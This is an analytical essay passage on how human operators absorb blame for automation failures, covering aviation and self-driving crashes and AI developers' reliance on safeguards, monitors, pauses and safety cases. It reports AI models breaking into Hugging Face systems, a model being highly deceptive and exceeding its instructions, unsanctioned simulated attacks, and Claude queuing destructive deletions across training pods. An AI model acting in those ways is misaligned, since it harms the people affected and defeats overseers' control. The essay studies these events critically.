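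Boeing relied on the pilots to deal with such a malfunction. It assumed they would recognise the unwanted movement and begin to counter it within about four seconds, in line with federal guidance, and could then use two switches to cut power to the motor that moved the tail. Boeing therefore did not class a malfunction as catastrophic, which allowed the software to depend on a single sensor. Congressional investigators later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

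Airline pilots had even less information, because Boeing had left the software out of their manuals. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around the new system. Boeing argued to regulators that the software's record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the MAX version had important differences that Boeing did not explain to pilots. For example, the tanker's version used more than one sensor. On the MAX, the false reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the pilots had to find the real problem among several apparent ones. Boeing's simulator tests had not included this combination.

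The crews made mistakes too. The Lion Air captain countered the software more than 20 times without using the switches, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, which Boeing had reminded pilots about after the first crash. But they left the engines at take-off power, and the plane flew so fast that the force on the tail made it too hard to adjust by hand. They turned the motor back on, and the software pushed the nose down again. American and French investigators objected that Ethiopia's final report had paid too little attention to the crew's actions.

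Boeing's chief executive suggested in April 2019 that the pilots had not always followed procedures completely, but the company received most of the blame. In January 2021, it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of deceiving the aviation regulator. About $1.8 billion went to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and $244 million to the government as a fine. Later that year, Boeing accepted sole liability in lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash. A jury acquitted a former Boeing test pilot, the only person prosecutors charged. In November 2025, a judge dismissed the case against the company after it reached a new agreement with the government.

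After the first crash, regulators let the fleet keep flying and relied on reminding pilots what to do. A second crash within five months, involving the same software, made it much harder to attribute the first to one crew's error.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the car's operator, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, established what happened in the last few seconds:

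| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The software detected Herzberg but did not identify her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 s | The software determined that a collision was imminent, then waited for one second |
| About 1 s | Vasquez looked back at the road |
| 0.2 s | The car sounded an alert and began to slow down |
| 0.02 s | Vasquez began to steer left |
| 0 s | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

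Uber's car was travelling at about 45 mph and was more than 110 metres away when it first detected the pedestrian. It tracked her until the collision but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had added a one-second pause to stop the car from braking for false alarms. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* explains that the system could not use emergency braking to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and relied on the operator instead. The system was not designed to warn the operator when it first became uncertain about what was ahead.

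The car, a modified Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the accident with the factory system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had also reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one in late 2017. Previously, one person had watched the road while the other dealt with the computer. Vasquez had to do both jobs, with nobody beside her to notice if her attention wandered.

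Vasquez looked down for about a third of the trip, towards the place where she had put her phone. Police found that the phone had been streaming a television programme, which she said she was only listening to. By the time she looked up, she could do very little, but the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. This ranks the operator's lapse above the decisions that made it likely. Uber could have predicted that some operators would stop paying attention, as the volunteers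 in the month-long driving trials did, but it rarely checked the recordings from the cameras in its cars. The agency addressed all six of its new recommendations to Uber, regulators and an association of state motor vehicle agencies, which had more power than operators to prevent another such crash.

Public blame quickly fell on Vasquez. Elish quotes Tempe's police chief, who said within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the backup driver were possible. In March 2019, prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

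Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed amount. It stopped testing on public roads for nine months and sold its self-driving division in 2020. The company therefore bore a financial cost, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime. Of these accidents, this one best fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, even though Vasquez made a serious mistake. She could have prevented the death by watching the road, but Uber could also have prevented it by leaving the Volvo's automatic braking on, which would have worked however tired or distracted the operator was.

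### The Tesla crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, which drivers must supervise. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

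The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the largely agreed facts. McGee acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at his speed. He also knew it was his job to react to stop signs. Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but he overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator. About a minute before the crash, a dashboard message warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator.

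The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not warn McGee about any of them or apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the crash, too late to be of much use to a driver who was looking at the floor. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking.

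McGee had also ignored Autopilot's attention warnings before, and in three months of owning the car he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the system locked him out for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the final trip, he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. The plaintiffs used this record against Tesla, which had logged the misuse without significantly restricting his use of Autopilot.

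They also had evidence of earlier government warnings. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, federal investigators recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers' attention more effectively. Tesla did not respond, according to the same order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Its owner's manual restricted Autopilot's steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers turn it on elsewhere, including on the two-lane road where McGee crashed. After a later investigation, the road safety regulator concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to disengage from driving because it did much of the driving itself and had only weak limits on its use. Tesla contends that the regulator had rejected the investigators' recommendations.

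In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed $42.6 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

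### The arguments over the verdict

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it. It also objected that the jury had heard irrelevant evidence about Elon Musk's statements, other accidents and Tesla's handling of data from the car. It conceded that any safety feature "may embolden a few reckless drivers", but argued that such features make many more people safer. It warned that manufacturers would stop offering a feature if they had to pay whenever a reckless driver misused it.

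That warning is most convincing for a feature like emergency braking, which acts only when the driver has failed to. It is less convincing for automatic steering on a road where the manual told drivers not to use it. Tesla could have blocked Autopilot there and kept emergency braking and collision warnings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) replies that neither such location limits nor cameras to monitor drivers were standard in 2019, and that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop suddenly for no reason. But Cadillac had been selling a system with location limits and a driver camera since 2017, so both were at least feasible.

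Tesla has a stronger argument about causation. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that blocking Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from speeding, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. Drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign. One expert, Mary Cummings, believed McGee had felt able to look down because he trusted the car to make up for his inattention. McGee did not testify to this, but he did say he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Risk compensation is therefore a plausible explanation for his behavior, but nobody can prove it from a single crash.

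The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective because drivers could use it on unsuitable roads and it did too little to keep them attentive, and that its name exaggerated what it could do. They did not claim that McGee was blameless. In Newsio's *Tesla asks for $243 million verdict to be tossed* (2025), their lead lawyer calls the crash a case of shared responsibility. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla acted "in reckless disregard of human life" (Fortune, 2025).

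Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states asked the court in a brief to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

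The size of Tesla's final bill depends heavily on the punitive damages:

| Decision on appeal | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uphold the whole verdict | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| Limit punitive damages to three times compensation | $42.6m | $127.8m | $170.4m |
| Limit punitive damages to the same amount as compensation | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.2m |
| Remove punitive damages | $42.6m | $0 | $42.6m |
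| Overturn Tesla's liability | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Tesla has also asked for the compensation to be cut to $23 million on the grounds that the jury overvalued the losses.

### Does the verdict count against the crumple-zone thesis?

The verdict disproves the strongest version of the thesis, that the operator always takes all the blame. Tesla argued that the driver, not its technology, was at fault, and lost. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* interprets the result as a warning that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver may no longer work with juries.

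Elish makes a narrower claim, expecting moral crumple zones to form mainly soon after a well-publicised accident, before a thorough inquiry. The Key Largo jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash, having considered internal records and expert testimony. McGee is also a poor example of an operator with limited control, because he had chosen to use Autopilot, was pressing the accelerator and could have seen the junction for 11 seconds. A verdict that gave him only a small share of the fault would have been hard to defend. His 67 per cent is somewhat more than the human's share in the vignette studies where a person and a machine both made a mistake, but his conduct was worse than the drivers' in those studies.

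The outcome also depended on who the victim was. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the Tesla drivers, according to Marquette University Law School. In most states, a driver who is 67 per cent at fault cannot collect any damages. If McGee had suffered a $10 million injury and sued, with the same division of fault, Tesla would have owed him $3.3 million in a state without such a rule and nothing in a state with one. An injured operator, or the family of one who died, can therefore bear the whole loss even when a jury finds the product defective. Marquette's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* mentions the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had died and the jury cleared Tesla.

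In the appeal, Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise legal group, argues that Florida law rules out punitive damages when someone other than the manufacturer bears the main responsibility. It relies on a 2025 decision by a Florida appeals court in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, and adds that Tesla met industry standards and took steps to reduce misuse. If the court accepts the first argument, the 67 per cent of the fault assigned to McGee, the driver, will save Tesla $200 million in punitive damages as well as reducing its share of the compensation. A company could then face punitive damages only when juries put most of the fault on its product, which they may seldom do while a human is legally in charge.

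### What accident files leave out

All of these cases came to public attention because something had failed, so they cannot show how often operators or safeguards prevented harm. Suppose a self-driving system makes 1,000 dangerous mistakes and its operators correct 990. Investigators would study ten crashes and might find an inattentive operator in every one. Someone who read only their reports could conclude that operators are useless, even though there would be 1,000 crashes without them. If the operators had corrected only ten mistakes, there would be 990 crashes, but each report could look much the same as the original ten. Telling the two situations apart requires counting the mistakes that did not end in a crash.

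Trials cover an even narrower selection of cases. Companies settle many claims before a jury hears them, often on confidential terms, and the remaining cases tend to be those in which the two sides disagree most about what a jury would do. Insurance Journal reports that many earlier lawsuits over Tesla's driving features were settled or dismissed. One large verdict is therefore weak evidence of what a typical injured person receives.

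Hindsight affects the investigations as well. Once people know that a light or a warning mattered, they easily conclude that the operator should have noticed it. At the time, it was one of perhaps dozens of signals, and on most days ignoring it would have had no consequences. An investigation can still establish how a particular failure happened. The Tempe timeline shows that the operator was the only remaining protection in the last second, and that single case is enough to show that the design was bad.

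Near misses can provide part of the missing comparison. One example is the crews who landed safely after losing their speed readings. Another is the Lion Air plane's flight on the evening before it crashed, when the same false sensor reading set off the same software with a different crew on board. An off-duty pilot was riding in the cockpit, and the crew used the switches to cut power to the motor and flew on to Jakarta. The captain's written report did not mention the switches or the continuous stall warning, and the next morning's crew took off without knowing that either had been involved.

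## Stronger AI systems released because safeguards exist

Boeing let the 737 MAX's software depend on a single sensor because it counted on pilots to correct a malfunction. Investigators established this from Boeing's internal records and evidence from two crashes. Nobody has comparable evidence about an AI company, but AI developers publish a good deal about why they release a model when they do.

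A safeguard has led to a riskier release only if two conditions are met. First, without the safeguard, the developer would have withheld the system, released it later, or released it to fewer people. Second, total risk rose, counting everyone who now uses the system and everyone they could harm. Depending on a safeguard is not a fault in itself. A swimming pool that opens only when lifeguards are on duty is using them properly, and it may be safer than the river where people would otherwise swim.

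### One model, two releases

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic explained the split when it launched the first such pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. In April it had given an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. It hoped to offer similar capabilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse, and by June it judged that it had them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company went from considering no existing safeguard sufficient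 to releasing a model publicly in under three months.

The safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. They pass such requests to a weaker model. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests) and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

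By Anthropic's own account, the general release depended on the safeguards. The company wrote that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that it accepted overly broad blocking so that it could launch earlier.

Whether total risk rose depends on what would have happened without the classifiers, so people who agree on how well they work can still disagree about whether they made the world safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing the model to vetted organisations carries 1 unit of risk a year, an unguarded public release would add 100, and the classifiers stop 95 per cent of the misuse. A guarded public release then adds 5 units. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept the model for vetted organisations, risk rises from 1 unit to 6. If competition would have pushed Anthropic into an unguarded release, the classifiers prevent 95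 units of risk.

In spring 2026 the first baseline was the realistic one, because Anthropic was withholding the model. It was less realistic by November, when OpenAI had released a model with its own highest rating for cyber capability and an attacker whom Fable 5.2 refused could try that model instead. Defenders had also had months to find and fix flaws with the restricted models. Settling the matter would require counting the attacks that people carried out with Fable and could not have carried out without it. Anthropic's launch documents instead report how well the classifiers did in tests.

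Filters against misuse also do little about a model's own mistakes. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 behaved deceptively or otherwise against its developer's intentions about as rarely as Claude Opus 4.8, which was already on general sale. But Anthropic advertised that the new models could work unattended for longer than any earlier Claude model. The safeguards made the release acceptable by reducing the risk of misuse, and the release therefore increased people's exposure to the models' own mistakes.

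Access to the less guarded version has widened too. In June, only existing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5. In September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, and by November organisations in those fields could apply. Vetting is the main safeguard for these users, and the people who do it will have more applications to judge.

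Some of the burden of protection falls on legitimate users. At launch, Fable 5 redirected most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, so a researcher on a harmless project got worse help. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic.

### Fewer prompts and longer runs

Claude Code's switch from permission prompts to auto mode is a smaller decision, but there is better data on it. Prompts limit how long an agent can work alone, because it stops at each one and waits for an answer. Anthropic gave this as a reason for the change in its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, writing that with prompts on, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away".

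At launch, Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, where an agent could do little damage. By August 2026, when auto mode became the default on most plans, the company advised manual review only for high-stakes changes. Some customers now work in ways that constant permission prompts would have made impractical. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished work in the morning.

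Many other users were already letting agents run unsupervised, since a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Auto mode gives those users a safeguard they didn't have. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted it because tiresome prompts were leading engineers to skip the checks. Auto mode also ignores users' broadest standing permissions, such as a rule that lets any Python program run.

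In the flagged sessions that Anthropic graded, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3 per cent of those under manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. If those rates held for all sessions, users who switched to auto mode and ran about 2.6 times as many sessions (6.3 divided by 2.4) would have as many sessions with such harm as before. If they increased their use further, they would have more.

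Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests (sets of proposed code changes). If exposure also grew by 25 per cent, harm would still fall by more than half. But the number of completed pull requests is a poor measure of exposure. An engineer who used to supervise an agent for two hours and now also leaves it running for eight hours overnight has increased its working time fivefold. If harm per hour fell by the same proportion as in the flagged sessions, total harm would nearly double.

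Anthropic counted sessions, not hours. If auto-mode sessions were already twice as long as manual ones, the 2.4 per cent would include the effect of the extra length, and working time would have to grow 5.25 times to cancel the gain.

Flagged sessions can't settle this, because the safety systems may have flagged the two kinds of session at different rates. Anthropic also drew them only from accounts that had agreed to share data. A better test would take random sessions, flagged or not, and count serious harm per hour of agent work and per user. The rollout allows a comparison, because most individual and team plans switched to the default on 14 August while enterprise customers could still choose. If harm per user fell on the plans that switched but not among enterprise customers, the drop could be attributed to the default.

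In a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode's check caught this, but auto mode also makes such long sessions more practical.

### OpenAI stops and starts

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence that safeguards can also restrain a developer. That summer, models being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety rules.

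| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capability |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra broadly |
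| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |

The first pause covered reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its behaviour) on the latest models meant for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The expense and delays suggest that OpenAI wanted more than the appearance of safety.

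The new monitoring also requires staff to make a decision. When an alert arrives, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and as Fortune (2026) reported, the procedures call for an immediate pause if they cannot. This rule has staff stop the run when they are in doubt. If they had to prove danger first, they would usually let an expensive run continue. The rule could still become less effective if most alerts turn out to be false, because the people on call may get used to reaching that conclusion.

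Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra also set OpenAI back. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had planned an October launch. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model was highly deceptive and willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for this, and answers the suspicion that it was a publicity stunt by pointing out that investors had been reacting badly to safety worries and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. However, OpenAI planned to keep building on the same base model and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the cancellation delayed the product line by only weeks.

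OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Critical, the company's most serious rating, required stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, judged that it had met this condition, and released the model 27 days after first determining that it might be Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

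OpenAI's safeguards on Astra included limits on access to its strongest cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned that the protections might interrupt legitimate work, and that users of ChatGPT or its coding agent might have to review flagged actions themselves. Part of the safety work therefore shifted to those users. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, though Jackson notes that it often seemed to know it was in a simulation.

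Without its rules, OpenAI might have released Astra sooner and with weaker protections, or it might have been too nervous to release it at all. The first seems more likely because OpenAI has close rivals. Still, in Trammell's model, safety work can backfire only if developers show some restraint, as both companies did in 2026 when they held back models and training runs. Such restraint is easier to find in AI now than it was when Trammell's essay appeared.

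### Safety cases

During its second pause, OpenAI turned to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats a full safety case, as used in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had added reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before it moves to the public.

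Requiring a safety case moves the burden of proof to the people who want to proceed, which should restrain them. But a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for decades, treated the work as a box-ticking exercise, and missed the hazard that destroyed it. An AI developer that writes its own safety case as a launch date approaches has a stronger motive than they did to assume its system is safe and just tick the boxes.

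### Rules that a company can rewrite

Most large developers now have written rules that tie stronger models to stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model at the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends what to require. Senior leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

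Rules like these can restrain a company because they fix a stopping point before anybody knows how profitable the next model will be. They also give staff and outsiders something to hold the company to. The opposing argument is that a condition for release soon comes to be treated as permission to release. Once the rules list the required safeguards, everyone who wants the release works on meeting them, and anyone who is still uneasy afterwards has no rule to point to. In August 2026 Anthropic came close to using its safeguards this way. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. That may have been true, but it presents a safeguard as a reason to keep going. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan,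 2026) reports that by September Anthropic had also taken steps to pause training while it investigated incidents of its own.

Developers have also loosened their safety rules when the rules were likely to restrict them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that the company has since removed that pledge. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* in February 2026 that stopping while competitors went ahead would not have helped anyone. OpenAI's 2025 revision took a milder approach, which allows the company to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully increase.

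Kaplan's reasoning has some merit, because a careful company that stops while reckless ones continue may reduce risk very little. But the promise was valuable because it applied even when stopping would hurt the company. A company that keeps its rules only until they would make it lose its lead shows its rivals that recklessness will work. Revisions can also make safeguards stricter. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework again, this time after real incidents, and the measures it had already adopted were stricter than before.

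Some of the rules now have legal force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic risks under a California law and systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act. It applies to models released to outsiders, and to internal models only in some cases. Several of the incidents that led to the 2026 pauses happened inside the companies, before release.

Jackson would let governments decide, arguing that a company's good intentions are a poor substitute for regulation when it profits from having the best model. The argument holds even if OpenAI decided well in September, because a rival could see the same test results and launch.

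### When safety research looked like capability research

Before companies published this much about their releases, critics focused on the research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) warned that safety work often makes models more capable as well, and urged researchers to favour work that improved safety relative to capability. The main example of safety work that also made models more capable was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Developers created it partly to control models, and it helped turn them into popular products. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, argued in 2023 that the work had still been worthwhile, partly because companies would have found another way to make chatbots useful.

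*Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) combined models' scores on general tests into a single capability score, then checked how closely results on safety tests followed it. Many did, including a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Scores on that test rose with general ability, so a company could report progress on "safety" merely by training a larger model. But stronger models did worse on a test that penalized knowledge useful for making weapons.

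That debate is dated, because every large developer now uses these training methods. But failure rates can still mislead. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic deny any inherent conflict between safety and capability because more powerful models follow users' intentions better most of the time, although their remaining failures can be more severe. If a model fails half as often but each failure does ten times the damage, it does five times as much damage overall, yet a test that only counts failures would show an improvement.

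### The people who labelled harmful text

People have often had to read examples of harmful text to train the filters that block it. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), the *Time* journalist Billy Perrigo described how OpenAI built such a filter before launching ChatGPT. Workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, labelled passages that included descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. The labels were used to train a detector that screened ChatGPT's output and could remove similar text from training data.

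Four of the workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally. Sama said it offered counselling, which workers described as rare and unhelpful. OpenAI called the classification of harmful material a necessary step in reducing it. That is a reasonable defence of the task, since the filter has spared a great many users from such text, but it doesn't explain the pay or the weak support.

Four interviews are too few to show how common the injury was, but evidence from social media moderators, who look at similar material for longer, suggests it can be widespread. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American moderators, including at least $1,000 for each of more than 11,000 people. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that a doctor had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Kenya. They were taking part in a lawsuit,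 so they may have been worse affected than their colleagues.

Labelling abusive text for the filter shifted harm onto the labellers, whether or not it made any release riskier. The developer measures how much abusive text the filter catches, and that figure leaves out injuries to labellers. Workers in Kenya had few alternatives, so they could not bargain for pay that made up for the danger.

Newer methods should reduce the exposure. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described filters trained largely on text that an AI wrote from a list of rules. People still do some of the work, however. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic on its Mythos-class models to help it detect attacks and reduce false alarms, and its privacy rules require it to log each time a person looks at the data.

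### Safety staff and the companies they work for

Safety researchers are far better paid and can leave, but critics think they help make a release acceptable. A company with respected safety staff can more easily reassure customers, regulators and new recruits. Even if these staff disagree with the company's direction, their presence may help it continue.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 September 2026. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the statement in which Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, not on safety. In Coxon's view, people at Anthropic understand the danger well but believe they must reach superintelligence before somebody less responsible does.

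Two colleagues who stayed largely agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees worry more than junior ones. These replies complicate the charge that employees who stay lend the company legitimacy, because Hubinger's warning carried weight due to the job he still held, and it did nothing to reassure the public.

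In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that former colleagues may take part in enormous harm if they continue their work, but that less conscientious people will take their places if they stop. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening controls and that it slows down when needed, according to *Digital Market Reports*.

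In October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, asked safety-minded staff at frontier AI companies to quit. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio acknowledges real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He also has an open interest in recruiting these staff, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit developing safer AI, and tells readers that it needs people like them.

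Bengio's advice would reduce risk only if the departures slowed the companies more than they weakened the safeguards. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra counts against the advice, because somebody inside OpenAI had to run the tests that the model failed. But staff also strengthened the protections on GPT-6 Astra, and the company then released it, which counts against staying. Staff who stay also have limited authority, at least on paper. Under OpenAI's framework, the advisers recommend and the leadership decides, so the leadership should take most of the blame if a release goes badly.

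Benton chose to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and had already investigated the Hugging Face incident. Researchers there can publish findings that a developer would rather keep quiet, and no launch date depends on those findings. METR cannot cancel a launch either. Benton wants companies to be required to disclose more and submit to independent assessment.

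## Laws and designs meant to relieve the human reviewer

Laws can relieve reviewers who carry the blame for actions they cannot judge. The European Union's AI Act mainly does this by giving them the means to judge, while British law on self-driving cars shifts the blame to someone else. Designers can also change the job itself, for example by sending reviewers fewer cases.

### Oversight duties in the EU's AI Act

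The AI Act places its oversight duties on companies and public bodies, so reviewers do not have to secure the conditions for good oversight by themselves. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier of a "high-risk" system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, override its output, halt it with a stop button or something similar, and "remain aware" of automation bias. If the system identifies people remotely from their faces or other features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive that check for police and border authorities, whose mistakes can lead to an arrest.

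Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must also choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the database agent in the earlier example counted as high-risk, a company that made the salesperson its overseer would break this rule. The rule usually wouldn't cover an ordinary coding agent, because the Act limits the high-risk label to safety components and sensitive uses such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings.

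None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

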